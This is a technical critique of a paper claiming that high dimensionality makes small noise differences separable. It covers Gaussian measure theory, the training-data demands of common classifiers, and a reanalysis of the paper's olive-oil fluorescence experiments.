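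Other covariance differences leave the classes equivalent if the relative differences in variance shrink quickly enough from one direction to the next. In *Relative Entropy and Mutual Information in Gaussian Statistical Field Theory*, Schröfl and Floerchinger (2023) studied a physics model in which a quantity varies randomly over a bounded region. A parameter called the mass controls how quickly the correlation between two points falls with distance. They proved that when two fields have different non-zero masses and the same standard boundary conditions, their relative entropy, a measure of how well the fields can be distinguished, is finite only in fewer than four dimensions.

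Splitting the field into waves shows why. For waves of high frequency q, the relative difference in variance falls like 1/q², so its square falls like 1/q⁴. In d dimensions, the number of waves near frequency q grows like q to the power d − 1. The sum of these squares over all waves is therefore finite when d is below 4. A spectrum varies along only one dimension, wavelength, so if two classes of spectra followed this model, even an infinitely fine detector could not separate them perfectly.

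### How does shared noise limit accuracy?

Correlation between features can also keep classes from becoming separable, even when their means differ by the same amount in every feature. If the means differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 1,000 independent features, the best possible accuracy is Φ(0.2 × √1,000 / 2), or 99.9%.

Now let every pair of features have a correlation of 0.1. The noise in feature k then has the same distribution as √0.1 × Z + √0.9 × εₖ, where Z is the same for all features of a sample and εₖ is independent for each feature. Averaging many features removes the independent part but leaves Z. The average behaves like a single feature with a shift of 0.2/√0.1 = 0.63 standard deviations. For p features,

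D² = 0.04p / (1 + 0.1(p − 1))

which approaches 0.4, so accuracy levels off at 62%. The table compares this case with the earlier ones.

| Features p | Shift 0.2, independent | Shift 0.2, correlation 0.1 | Shift 1/k, independent | Shift 1/√k, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% | 69% | 69% |
| 10 | 62% | 59% | 73% | 80% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% | 74% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 62% | 74% | 91% |
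| No limit | 100% | 62% | 74% | 100% |

Correlation lowers accuracy here because the shift points in the same direction as the shared noise. If half of the 1,000 features shift up by 0.2 and the other half shift down, the ideal rule can subtract one half from the other, which cancels Z. Its accuracy is then 99.96%, slightly higher than with independent features.

### When can curves be classified almost perfectly?

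Delaigle and Hall (2012) studied this question for curves well before the spectroscopy paper. *Achieving near perfect classification for functional data* showed that perfect classification is often possible in the limit of large training samples, and that linear methods often achieve it. They contrasted this with conventional problems, where the number of features is fixed.

Berrendero, Cuevas and Torrecilla (2015), in *On near perfect classification and functional Fisher rules via reproducing kernels*, connected this result to the Feldman–Hájek theorem. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, they split the curves into uncorrelated component shapes. If the mean difference along shape j is μⱼ and the variance is θⱼ, the lowest possible error is

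1 − Φ(½ √(μ₁²/θ₁ + μ₂²/θ₂ + …))

when the sum is finite, and zero when it is infinite. Berrendero and colleagues proved that a finite sum means the classes are equivalent and an infinite one means they are mutually singular. Delaigle and Hall's classifier weights each component by μⱼ/θⱼ, adds up the results to get a single number, and chooses the class with the nearer mean. When the sum is infinite, it uses only the first r components and lets r grow.

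Separability depends on how smooth the mean difference is compared with the noise. One case Berrendero and colleagues discuss is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Time t runs from 0 to 1, and the noise at time t has a standard deviation of √t. For a mean difference m(t) that starts at zero, D² is the integral of the squared slope of m. If m is a straight line from 0 to 1, D = 1 and the accuracy is 69%, however finely we sample the curve.

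The curve m(t) = 0.1√t is steeper near zero. It shifts the mean by 0.1 standard deviations at every point, and the integral of its squared slope is infinite, so the classes are mutually singular. But each point mostly repeats its neighbours' noise, so with 1,000 equally spaced points the best possible accuracy is only 53%, compared with 94% if the noise were independent. Reaching 99% would require a number of points more than 3,700 digits long.

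Cuesta-Albertos and Dutta (2016), in *On Perfect Classification for Gaussian Processes*, extended the approach to classes with different covariances. Their rule measures a sample's squared distance from each class mean, in units of that class's variance, and averages it over the dimensions. For the correct class, the average approaches 1. If the means are equal and one covariance is *a* times the other, the average for the wrong class approaches *a* or 1/*a*, so any *a* other than 1 gives perfect classification in the limit. They also note that when the means differ by 1/√k standard deviations in the kth dimension, the effect on the average shrinks to zero and the rule becomes useless, although Delaigle and Hall's linear rule is perfect in the limit.

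Vidal, Leman and Aguilera (2024), in *Functional independent component analysis by choice of norm*, found a sign of singularity that doesn't require class labels. They considered two equally common classes with the same covariance and projected the curves onto the direction that best separates the classes. The kurtosis of the projected values, a measure based on their fourth power, approaches 1 exactly when perfect classification becomes possible. One is the lowest possible kurtosis, and it occurs only when a variable takes two values equally often.

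Wang et al. (2021), in *Optimal Imperfect Classification for Gaussian Functional Data*, argue that perfect classification is often impossible in practice because the error of the ideal rule may not approach zero. They therefore study how well classifiers can do when it does not.

### Does the result extend to data that aren't Gaussian?

Real spectra are usually not Gaussian, so Michelucci and Venturini rely on a theorem about Gaussian mixtures. To sample from a mixture, one picks a Gaussian distribution at random from a list, with fixed probabilities, and then draws from it. Michelucci (2026) proved in *The Feldman-Hájek Dichotomy for Countable Gaussian Mixtures and their Asymptotic Separability* that two mixtures are mutually singular if every component of one is mutually singular with every component of the other.

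The proof constructs a set that separates the mixtures. For components i of the first mixture and j of the second, let Aᵢⱼ be a set that has probability 1 under i and 0 under j. The intersection of these sets over all j still has probability 1 under i, and it has probability 0 under every j because it lies inside each Aᵢⱼ. The union of these intersections over all i is the separating set. One step in the printed proof instead bounds the intersection by the union of the Aᵢⱼ, which doesn't work. The argument doesn't require the components to be Gaussian.

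Michelucci also describes a "mixed case", in which at least one component of the first mixture is equivalent to a component of the second. The mixtures then overlap, and no rule can separate them perfectly. For example, if 10% of the samples in each class come from the same Gaussian distribution and all other pairs of components are mutually singular, the best possible accuracy is 95%. Adding features cannot raise this limit if the shared component stays the same in both classes.

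Michelucci and Venturini argue that the theorem effectively applies to any data set, because mixtures can approximate any distribution as closely as we like. But a close approximation doesn't preserve equivalence or singularity. For example, multiplying samples from an infinite-dimensional Gaussian distribution by 1.001, 1.0001 and so on produces distributions that approach the original, in the sense that the average of any bounded continuous function converges. Yet each of them is mutually singular with the original. If singular approximations were enough, we could approximate one of two identical classes this way and conclude that the classes are perfectly separable. Their experiment S1, which used identical classes, rules this out.

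A stricter approximation does preserve accuracy. If each mixture is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the class it represents, the best possible accuracy for the mixtures is within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy for the true classes. But if the true classes overlap by more than the approximation error, the mixtures must overlap too, so at least one pair of their components isn't mutually singular. An analyst would have to check every pair of components before applying the theorem.

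### What does separation of measure add?

Santoro and colleagues proved a result that looks much closer to the original claim. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two samples. The kernel turns each sample x into a function k(x, ·), which is a point in a space of infinitely many dimensions. For each class, they define a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as that class's points.

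These Gaussians are mutually singular whenever the original distributions differ at all, provided the kernel is bounded and can approximate any continuous function that fades to zero at large distances. Santoro and colleagues call this the separation of measure phenomenon. The main requirement on the original distributions is that no single point has positive probability.

The separation comes from the covariance. In the kernel's space, changing from one class to the other amounts to multiplying functions by the ratio of the class densities. Condition 3 would require multiplication by this ratio minus 1 to be a Hilbert–Schmidt operator, meaning that its effect fades away over infinitely many directions. That is possible only if the ratio minus 1 is zero, so the classes would have to be identical. Santoro and colleagues proved that differences in the means alone never make these Gaussians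 mutually singular.

This doesn't make individual samples easier to classify. The two mutually singular distributions are Gaussians built from the averages of each class, and the transformed samples generally don't follow them. Transforming a sample can't add information about its class, so the best possible accuracy is still (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the original distributions. For a single feature with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 1.1 in the other, the associated Gaussians are mutually singular, but the best possible classifier is right only 52.3% of the time.

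The result is more useful for testing whether two whole collections of samples come from the same distribution. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (Santoro and Panaretos, 2025) builds such a test on it. With unlimited data, their measure of the difference would be zero for identical distributions and infinite for all others. With finite samples, they need a regularisation term to keep the measure stable, and they shuffle samples between the two groups to estimate how large it gets by chance. They report large gains in power over existing tests, especially for weak differences in many dimensions.

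### What does this mean for a detector with 1,000 channels?

With 1,000 channels, all the sums above are finite, so two Gaussian classes that vary in every direction are equivalent, and the best possible accuracy is below 100%. Michelucci and Venturini acknowledge that such classes always overlap in finite dimensions, but treat about 1,000 dimensions as a good approximation to infinity.

The theorem can't justify this approximation, because any 1,000 features could be the start of either kind of sequence. If all later features are independent noise with the same distribution in both classes, the two classes' distributions over the infinite sequence are equivalent. If the mean of each later feature instead differs between the classes by 0.001 standard deviations, the distributions are mutually singular. The accuracy on the first 1,000 features is the same in both cases.

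A classifier can still be highly accurate when the classes are equivalent. If the features are independent and the kth is shifted by 5/k standard deviations, the classes are equivalent, but the best possible accuracy approaches 99.9% as features are added.

A real detector's accuracy depends on the size of the sum over its own channels. Reaching 99% accuracy through mean differences requires a D of at least 4.65. If 1,000 uncorrelated directions contribute equally, that is a shift of 0.15 standard deviations in each. If the classes differed only in spread, their standard deviations would have to differ by about 11% in every direction.

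Spectra usually have far fewer independent directions than channels, since neighbouring channels tend to vary together. In a correlated version of experiment N1, Michelucci and Venturini used noise whose correlation is 0.95 between neighbours and falls geometrically with distance. If the mean of every channel shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, 1,000 such channels provide as much evidence as 27 independent ones, and the best possible accuracy is 70%, compared with 99.9% if all 1,000 were independent.

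If the noise follows the same law, doubling the number of channels over the same range of wavelengths raises the correlation between neighbouring channels to 0.975 and leaves accuracy at 70%. Doubling the range at the original spacing, with the same shift in the new channels, raises accuracy to 77%.

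## How much training data does a classifier need to exploit the difference?

The best possible accuracy is that of a rule based on the exact distributions of both classes. A real classifier has to estimate these distributions from training samples, and its estimation errors add up over the features just as the evidence does. Michelucci and Venturini acknowledge this problem, writing that even when two classes are perfectly separable in principle, a particular type of model may have low accuracy because the boundary is too complex for it to learn.

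How much data a classifier needs depends on what it has to estimate. A few samples can be enough to learn a threshold on a single number, but hundreds may not be enough to learn how every pair of features varies together.

### How do errors in the estimated means add up?

The nearest-centroid classifier averages the training samples of each class and assigns a new sample to the class with the closer average. Suppose the features are independent with standard deviation 1, there are m training samples per class, and the squared differences between the class means add up to D². If the classifier used the true means instead of sample averages, it would reach the best possible accuracy, Φ(D/2).

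Let w be the difference between the two estimated averages. It equals the true difference plus an error with variance 2/m in every feature. These errors add 2p/m to the squared length of w:

‖w‖² ≈ D² + 2p/m

The classifier in effect projects each new sample onto the direction of w. The errors point in random directions, so they don't increase the separation between the classes. After projection, the class means are about D²/‖w‖ apart and the noise has standard deviation 1. A threshold halfway between them gives

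accuracy ≈ Φ(D² / (2√(D² + 2p/m)))

In the last section, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in each of 1,000 independent features gave a D² of 40 and a best possible accuracy of 99.9%. With ten training samples per class, the errors add 200 to the squared length of w, and accuracy falls to 90%. If we add 99,000 features with identical distributions in both classes, the best possible accuracy stays at 99.9%, but the errors now add 20,000 and accuracy drops to 56%, an effect statisticians call noise accumulation.

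The table compares useless extra features with extra features that also shift by 0.2, again with ten training samples per class.

| Features p | Accuracy if only 1,000 features shift | Accuracy if every feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 4,000 | 75% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 67% | above 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 56% | above 99.99% |

More features therefore help if they carry enough signal, even when the classifier estimates each mean poorly. When these estimation errors dominate, accuracy depends on D²/√(p/m), so adding features raises accuracy only if D² grows faster than √p. More samples also help. With 100,000 features of which 1,000 shift, about 1,000 training samples per class bring accuracy back to 90%.

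Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, derived a more exact formula with two small extra terms, which lower the 90.2% in the first row to 89.5%. They write in their discussion that the error falls if p grows while D² stays fixed, but their formula implies that it rises.

They also proved that suitably reducing the dimension improves this classifier for any finite number of training samples, although no processing can improve the ideal rule. The reduction has to keep the whole difference between the class means. Reducing 1,000 features to 100 combinations of them in this way would raise accuracy in the example from 90% to about 99%.

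We can learn such a reduction from enough unlabelled samples. When we pool both classes, the variance along the line between their means is 1 + D²/4, or 11 in the example, compared with 1 in every direction perpendicular to it.

### When does selecting features help?

In *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, Fan and Fan (2008) proved that noise accumulation can make a similar classifier no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. Their classifier also estimates each feature's variance. If D² is small compared with √(p/N), its worst-case accuracy approaches 50%. For uncorrelated features and equal class sizes, their limit agrees with the formula above when the errors dominate.

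Fan and Fan recommend keeping only the features whose training means differ most between the classes, relative to their noise. They proved that this method finds all the useful features with probability approaching 1, provided that few features are useful and the differences between their class means are not too small for the sample size.

Whether feature selection works depends on how the difference is distributed across features. Suppose 10 of 100,000 features shift by 2 standard deviations each, so that D² is again 40. With ten training samples per class, the standard error of a difference in means is √(2/10) = 0.45. If the noise variance is known, keeping only the features whose means differ by more than 3.5 standard errors retains about 8 useful features and 47 useless ones. Accuracy rises from 56% with all features to about 91%.

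If the same D² comes from 1,000 features that shift by 0.2 each, the same cut-off retains only about one of them. Accuracy falls to about 51% because selection has removed most of the evidence.

### How much do useless features hurt ordinary classifiers?

*Noise Accumulation in High Dimensional Classification and Total Signal Index* (Elman, Minnier and colleagues, 2020) simulated this problem with 100 training samples per class. Between 2 and 10 features had different means, and useless features were added up to a total of 5,000. The paper tested random forests, boosted trees (which add many small decision trees in sequence) and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary with a wide margin. The table gives median test accuracies with 5,000 features and two calculated columns.

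| Features that differ | Ideal rule | Centroid formula | Linear SVM | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, by 3 standard deviations | above 99.99% | 91% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 6, by 3 | 99.99% | 79% | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 2, by 3 | 98% | 61% | 60.5% | 92.5% | 97% |
| 10, by 1 | 94% | 65% | 65% | 80.5% | 90% |

The centroid formula predicts the SVM's accuracy to within about half a percentage point. This makes sense because the boundary with the widest margin is close to a simple average of the samples when features far outnumber them. The formula in this column adjusts for the SVM software's default standardisation, which divides each feature by its overall standard deviation. That deviation is larger for features that differ between the classes, so the most useful features lose weight. Without the adjustment, the formula gives 99.9% in the first row.

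Tree-based methods split on one feature at a time and can ignore most useless ones, which probably explains their advantage. Useless features still reduce their accuracy, and in the last row the random forest is 14 points below the ideal rule.

More data narrowed this difference. When Elman and colleagues increased the training set from 200 to 5,000 samples, the random forest's accuracy in the last row rose from 80.5% to 91.7%. With weaker shifts of about 0.32 in the same ten features, the ideal rule is 69% accurate, but the random forest reached 50% with 200 samples and only 60% with 5,000.

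They also increased the useful and useless features in proportion. With 200 samples, the random forest's accuracy rose from 80.5% with 10 useful features out of 5,000 to 98.5% with 90 out of 45,000. The nearest-centroid formula also predicts an increase, because D² then grows in proportion to p.

### What does estimating correlations cost?

LDA estimates the covariance between every pair of features as well as the class means. It then has to invert the estimated covariance matrix, which magnifies the estimation errors. For independent features, inversion multiplies the distance between the projected class means by about 1/(1 − p/N) and the noise by about 1/(1 − p/N)^1.5. Together, these changes multiply the number inside Φ by √(1 − p/N).

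With 1,000 features, D² = 40 and 550 training samples per class, the nearest-centroid classifier is 99.9% accurate. LDA is only about 82% accurate on the same data, because N is barely larger than p. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford explain that when p exceeds N, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so ordinary LDA fails. They suggest setting all the estimated covariances to zero and keeping only the variances, which is known as naive Bayes.

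In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) compared the two approaches for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. For LDA, they replaced the missing inverse with a pseudo-inverse, which uses only the directions that the training samples span. The worst-case accuracy of this version falls to 50% as p/N grows without limit. Their proof uses independent features. In that case, the spanned directions are random and contain only about N/p of the squared difference in means.

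Naive Bayes does better in the worst case, even though it assumes the features are independent, which is usually false. The accuracy it loses depends on K, the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance along the uncorrelated directions of the standardised features. If the means and variances are known, ignoring the correlations multiplies the number inside Φ by at least 2√K/(1 + K). Bickel and Levina put K at about 30 for a set of gene measurements from leukaemia patients. With this K, naive Bayes is at least 79% accurate when the best possible accuracy is 99%.

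For noise with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring channels, as in experiment N1, K approaches 1,521 and the guaranteed accuracy is only 55%. This figure is for the worst possible mean difference, and many others reduce accuracy much less.

Bickel and Levina's result is compatible with Fan and Fan's finding that a similar classifier can do no better than guessing, because the two papers make different assumptions about the means. Bickel and Levina required the means to decay at a known rate along the sequence of features, so the classifier could shrink its estimates for later features towards zero. Fan and Fan dropped this requirement and used the training averages without shrinking them.

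### How many samples does a difference in variance need?

When two classes differ only in the size of their noise, a classifier can learn the difference from very few samples. If the features are independent and the common mean is known, the ideal rule compares the sum of squares, S, with a threshold. The classifier therefore only has to estimate the average of S in each class, and one sample with many features gives a precise estimate.

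With 5,000 features and class standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, a classifier needs only one training sample per class to exceed 99.9% accuracy. It sets its threshold halfway between the two samples' values of S. With 500 features, the best possible accuracy is 93%. Training on one sample per class gives an average accuracy of 89%, and training on ten per class brings accuracy within one percentage point of that maximum.

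This works because the analyst has set the classifier to use each sample's length. QDA is not given this information and estimates a full covariance matrix for each class, with p(p + 1)/2 separate entries, or 125,250 per class for 500 features.

Experiment N3 trained QDA on 800 samples per class. With this much data, 500 features and a 10% gap in standard deviation, we estimate that ordinary QDA would be about 51% accurate, compared with 93% for the ideal rule. Inverting the estimated covariance matrices inflates new samples' squared distance from the centre, measured in units of the estimated variance, by an average factor of 1/(1 − p/m) = 2.7. This favours the class with the larger variance, so QDA would assign about 85% of all samples to it, whatever their true class.

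Michelucci and Venturini used a regularised version, with the regularisation parameter set to 0.4. If this parameter works as in scikit-learn, it replaces each estimated covariance matrix with 60% of itself plus 40% of the identity matrix. This avoids very small variances, which cause the largest errors when inverted. By the same calculation, regularisation raises accuracy from 51% to only about 57% for a 10% gap. For a 50% gap, accuracy is about 97%, consistent with the paper's finding that hundreds of features give near-perfect accuracy for modest gaps.

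N3's conclusion that small gaps become highly separable is therefore doubtful for QDA trained on 800 samples per class, although it holds for the ideal rule.

### Why did correlated noise slow the classifier in experiment N1?

When neighbouring channels had correlated noise in experiment N1, accuracy rose more slowly as the gap in standard deviation grew. Michelucci and Venturini conclude that correlation slows the effect of high dimensionality but doesn't stop it. The slowdown comes from the classifier, because the best possible accuracy is the same with and without correlation.

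In the correlated version, one class's covariance matrix is s² times the other's, so an ideal rule can remove the correlations from both classes at once, which makes the problem identical to the uncorrelated one. With the mean shifts in the last section, however, correlation could lower the best possible accuracy.

Ordinary QDA would not have needed more training data either. Its predictions don't change under a reversible linear transformation of the features, so its average accuracy is the same for correlated and independent noise. Regularisation removes this property because it adds the same constant to the variance in every direction.

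With a correlation of 0.95, the variances along the uncorrelated directions range from about 0.03 to 39. The added 0.4 is larger than the estimated variance in about seven out of eight directions and hides most of the class difference there. Even with unlimited training data, 500 correlated channels would then give this classifier about as much evidence for a small gap as 80 independent ones.

The paper mentions the same slowdown for experiment N2, but limited training data can't be the reason there, because N2 used the sum of squares and fitted nothing. When features are correlated, a few directions with large variance dominate the sum of squares, so it is no longer the ideal rule. With 5,000 such channels and a 10% gap, the best threshold on this sum is about 86% accurate, whereas an ideal rule that first removed the correlations would exceed 99.99%.

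### Why can nearest neighbours fail when a perfect rule exists?

A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training sample can score 50% on classes that differ in variance, no matter how many features there are. Hall, Marron and Neeman explained this failure in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data* (2005) by letting the number of features grow while the number of samples stays fixed.

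If the p features are independent with standard deviation 1, all pairs of samples are about √(2p) apart. Three samples therefore form an almost equilateral triangle, four form an almost regular tetrahedron, and more than four form the higher-dimensional equivalent, an almost regular simplex. Nearly all the randomness is in the orientation of this shape. When Hall and colleagues simulated three samples, the triangle was recognisable in 20 dimensions and almost exactly equilateral in 20,000.

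With two classes, each forms its own simplex, and the distances depend on their variances. The squared distance per feature between two samples is the sum of their variances, plus the squared difference in means if there is one. For equal means and variances of 1 in class A and 1.21 in class B, the squared distances per feature are

- 2 between two samples from A
- 2.21 between a sample from A and one from B
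- 2.42 between two samples from B

A new sample from A is closer to the training samples from A than to those from B. But a new sample from B is also closer to A, at 2.21, than to its own class, at 2.42. The classifier therefore assigns every sample to A, the class with the smaller variance, and misclassifies all of B. More features make this outcome more certain.

The distances still contain the information needed to separate the classes. With 5,000 features and a single training sample from A, we can classify new samples with about 99% accuracy by checking whether their squared distance to that sample is below 2.1 per feature. The nearest-neighbour classifier fails because it only checks which distance is shortest.

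This may help explain why k-nearest neighbours needed larger differences than the other classifiers in experiment N4. Michelucci and Venturini suggest the reason is that neighbourhoods are less informative in 50 dimensions. When the spreads differ, samples from the wider class also tend to have neighbours from the narrower one.

A large enough difference in means can overcome the problem. Hall and colleagues proved that the nearest-neighbour rule's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of features grows, if the average squared difference in means exceeds the difference in variance. In the example, this requires a shift of about 0.46 in every feature.

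The nearest-centroid classifier and the linear SVM need a smaller shift, because averaging m training samples divides the variance of the centroid by m. If both classes have m samples, the squared shift only has to exceed 1/m of the difference between their variances. With ten samples per class, a shift of about 0.14 is enough.

Simulations by Hall and colleagues agreed with these limits. They used 16 training samples per class and variances of 20 and 4. In theory, the required shift is then 1 for the SVM and the nearest-centroid rule, and 4 for nearest neighbours. With 1,000 features, the error rates dropped sharply near these values. The changes were more gradual with 10 or 100 features.

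### Can extra training samples lower accuracy?

Adding training samples to only one class can make the nearest-centroid classifier less accurate. The average of a larger class contains less noise, so it is closer to new samples from both classes. Suppose the two classes have equal variances and contain m₁ and m₂ training samples. Hall and colleagues' result then implies that the classifier assigns every new sample to the larger class when the squared shift per feature, divided by the variance, is less than the difference between 1/m₁ and 1/m₂.

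In the earlier example with 1,000 features and a shift of 0.2, accuracy was 90% with ten training samples per class. If one class has 20 training samples and the other still has 10, Turgeman and Tirer's formula gives an accuracy of 68% when new samples come equally often from each class. The classifier correctly labels nearly all new samples from the class with 20 training samples, but only about 36% of those from the other class.

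The extra samples do contain useful information. The expected squared distance to an average of m samples includes p/m from noise. Subtracting this amount before comparing the distances raises accuracy to about 93%, higher than with ten samples in each class.

### Do new samples pile up as well?

When features outnumber training samples, the training samples collapse to a single point per class. New samples can do the same, but only if the classes differ and only as the number of features grows toward infinity.

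Suppose every feature shifts by 0.2 between the classes and there are ten training samples per class. We project new samples onto w, the difference between the training averages. The centres of the two classes of new samples are 2.6 standard deviations apart with 1,000 features and 26 apart with 100,000. The standard deviation within each class stays at 1, so it becomes smaller relative to the gap as features are added. With any number of features, the training averages are about six times as far apart as the centres of the new samples, so a plot of the training data exaggerates the separation.

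Strong correlations can prevent this piling, because new samples remain spread out along the directions in which many features vary together. *Double data piling leads to perfect classification* (Chang, Ahn and Jung, 2021) proves that, when the noise has a few such directions, a different direction calculated from the training data alone can still make independent test samples pile up and give perfect classification in the limit. This direction comes from a form of LDA that subtracts a constant from the estimated variances, whereas ordinary regularisation adds one.

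### How fast can a classifier learn to separate curves?

Curves such as spectra have, in principle, infinitely many features. Without further assumptions about the classes, a classifier's worst-case error on such data approaches its minimum only logarithmically as the number of samples, N, grows. If the excess error falls as 1/ln N, halving it requires squaring N, for example from 1,000 to a million.

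Wakayama and Imaizumi (2021) showed in *Fast convergence on perfect classification for functional data* that the error of a kernel-based classifier falls exponentially with the number of samples under Delaigle and Hall's condition for near-perfect classification. In the Gaussian case, this condition means an infinite D². They attribute this fast rate to a margin between the classes, which leaves few samples near the boundary, where small errors in the classifier would matter.

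## Do the olive-oil spectra show classification from noise alone?

Simulations can show that small differences in noise add up over many features, but they can't show how often this explains a classifier's accuracy on real measurements. Michelucci and Venturini looked for evidence in spectra of Spanish olive oils. A classifier predicted an oil's grade from parts of the spectrum that they believed contained only noise. They concluded that high dimensionality had let the classifier separate the grades using tiny statistical differences. The accuracies are probably sound, but a simple difference in light level across a few pixels could explain them equally well.

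### What did the experiments do?

The oils are graded extra virgin (the best), virgin, or lampante (unfit to eat unless refined). An LED illuminates each oil with light of about 395 nm. Pigments such as chlorophyll absorb some of this light and emit red light, with a strong peak near 678 nm. A spectrometer records the spectrum as intensities at 1,024 detector pixels, each of which is a feature.

The paper compared extra virgin oils with lampante oils, whose spectra look clearly different, and with virgin oils, which are harder to tell apart from extra virgin. It used raw spectra but cut out the region between 380 and 420 nm, where scattered LED light forms a peak. The peak is obvious in extra virgin and virgin oils but almost absent in lampante oils, which absorb more blue and ultraviolet light, so keeping it would have made lampante oils too easy to distinguish.

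The classifier was a random forest of 100 decision trees, which each split the data on one pixel at a time and then vote on the class. The table gives the main results. The paper reports leave-one-out accuracy for the whole spectrum, the random pixels and the windows, but doesn't name the test it used after shuffling.

| Input to the classifier | Extra virgin or lampante | Extra virgin or virgin |
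|---|---|---|
| None (always answers "extra virgin") | 63% | 60% |
| Whole spectrum | 90% | 80% |
| 15–20 random pixels from the first 50 | above 85% | above 85% |
| Windows of 400 pixels | about 80% | about 80% |
| Whole spectrum, pixels shuffled the same way in every spectrum | 82% | 81% |
| Whole spectrum, pixels shuffled differently in each spectrum | about 60% | about 60% |

### Did the test hold out whole oils?

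The measurements come from an earlier study, *Exploration of Spanish Olive Oil Quality with a Miniaturized Low-Cost Fluorescence Sensor* (2021), in which Venturini, Sperti and colleagues measured 12 extra virgin, 8 virgin and 7 lampante oils 20 times each, producing 540 spectra. The 2026 paper lists the same class sizes but gives the total as 24 oils instead of 27. Its baselines also fit these class sizes, since 12 of 19 is 63% and 12 of 20 is 60%.

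Leaving out one spectrum at a time would keep 19 near-copies from the same oil in the training data. The 2021 paper shows how much this leakage can matter. It reports an average accuracy of 100% for a random forest on all three grades, over 100 random splits into 80% training and 20% test data.

The spread of the scores shows that these splits assigned individual spectra, not whole oils, to the training and test sets. One of the other methods averaged 93%, with a standard deviation of 2 points between splits. The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 2.5 points for a test set of 108 spectra, but 11 points for a test set of about five whole oils. Almost every test spectrum therefore came from an oil that also had spectra in the training data.

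If Michelucci and Venturini had left out single spectra in the 2026 paper, their random forest would probably have scored close to 100% again, especially as it only had to separate two grades at a time. Its scores of 90% and 80% suggest that they left out whole oils. The group had already done this with largely the same oils in *Physico-chemical properties extraction from the fluorescence spectrum with 1D-convolutional neural networks* (Venturini, Sperti and colleagues, 2022), removing all 20 spectra of one oil at each step. Michelucci and Venturini also write that their test ensures generalisation to unseen oils. Leakage between repeats is therefore unlikely to explain the 2026 results.

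The effective sample size is then 19 or 20 oils, however many spectra each one contributed. If a classifier gets 16 of 19 oils right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 60% to 97%. Misclassifying one more oil lowers the accuracy by about five percentage points, so the differences among the table's accuracies between 80% and 90% may be due to chance.

### Can shuffled pixels still carry chemical information?

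In experiments Ra1 and Rb1 (a marks the comparison with lampante oils, b the one with virgin oils), Michelucci and Venturini shuffled the pixels of every spectrum into the same random order. This destroys the shape of the peaks, but accuracy was still 82% and 81%, respectively. They argue that a peak can't exist in a shuffled spectrum, so the classification can't have depended on a chemical interpretation of the spectra.

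A random forest doesn't use the order of its features, so this test can't show whether it used chemical information. Shuffling moves the intensity at 678 nm to a different column, but that column is the same for every oil, so a tree can split on it exactly as before. Lemaître (2018) says in *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?*, a message on the scikit-learn mailing list, that the library's trees already go through the features in shuffled order. Shuffling the columns therefore has about the same effect as retraining the forest with a different random seed.

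The fall from 90% to 82% for lampante oils amounts to one or two oils. It can't be due to the loss of the peaks either, so it must come from randomness in training or some other change in the procedure.

The test would be informative for a classifier that combines neighbouring pixels, such as the convolutional neural network with 40-pixel-wide filters that Venturini and colleagues used in their 2022 study. If such a network kept its accuracy after the shuffle, that would show it didn't need the shapes of the peaks, though it could still be using their heights.

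Experiments Ra2 and Rb2 shuffled the pixels of each spectrum in a different order, and accuracy fell to about the baseline. The paper calls the contrast between the two shuffles a "definitive multi-stage proof" that the classifier relied on the covariance of non-chemical artefacts. But separate shuffles also scramble the average spectrum of each class and all the chemical information tied to a wavelength. The height of the chlorophyll peak is still among the 1,024 numbers, but in a different column for each spectrum. The drop in accuracy shows that the forest relied on each pixel staying in the same column, which would be true whether it used chemistry, stray light or covariance.

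The result does count against the explanation that the grades differed mainly in their overall noise level, as the simulated classes did. Shuffling a spectrum doesn't change its mean or its sum of squares. In the simulations with independent noise, the ideal rule uses only the sum of squares, so it would be just as accurate after separate shuffles. If the grades differed in the same way, shuffling would have preserved the information needed to separate them.

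However, a random forest detects such information poorly. A modest difference in spread barely shows in a single pixel, and a forest trained on fewer than 20 oils has little chance of combining many such weak splits.

The forest probably missed a much larger difference too. In the 2021 measurements, extra virgin oils generally fluoresced more strongly than lampante oils, so the highest value in a spectrum should help identify the grade even after each spectrum's values are shuffled separately. A better test would give the classifier the mean, maximum and sum of squares of each spectrum directly.

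As further support, the paper plots the covariance matrices of extra virgin and lampante oils, which look different. But these matrices come from only 12 and 7 oils, and any two groups this small would produce different matrices. The average spectra of the two grades also differ, and the plot can't show which difference the forest used.

### Are 20 pixels enough to count as high-dimensional?

Experiments Ra3 and Rb3 used only the first 50 pixels, in a region the paper describes as noise without any chemical fingerprint. Michelucci and Venturini trained random forests on 2 to 35 of these pixels chosen at random, with 20 different selections for each number of pixels. Accuracy rose steeply as pixels were added and was above 85% with 15–20 pixels. They regard this as evidence that even infinitesimal differences become separable as dimensions are added.

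With so few pixels, the differences can't be infinitesimal. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the ideal rule would reach 85% accuracy with 20 pixels only if, in every pixel, the means differed by about 0.46 standard deviations or the standard deviations differed by about 40%. A trained forest would need larger differences.

Adding many more pixels also brought little or no benefit. The whole spectrum, with more than 900 pixels after the cut, gave accuracies of 90% and 80%, about the same as 20 pixels did. If small differences had been accumulating over independent pixels, accuracy should have kept rising.

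The instrument's optics may explain why it didn't. The spectrometer blurs light over about 30 pixels, according to the 2022 paper by Venturini and colleagues, so 50 neighbouring pixels contain fewer than two independent readings of the light. Each pixel adds its own electronic noise, but variation in light level between oils of the same grade affects all the pixels together.

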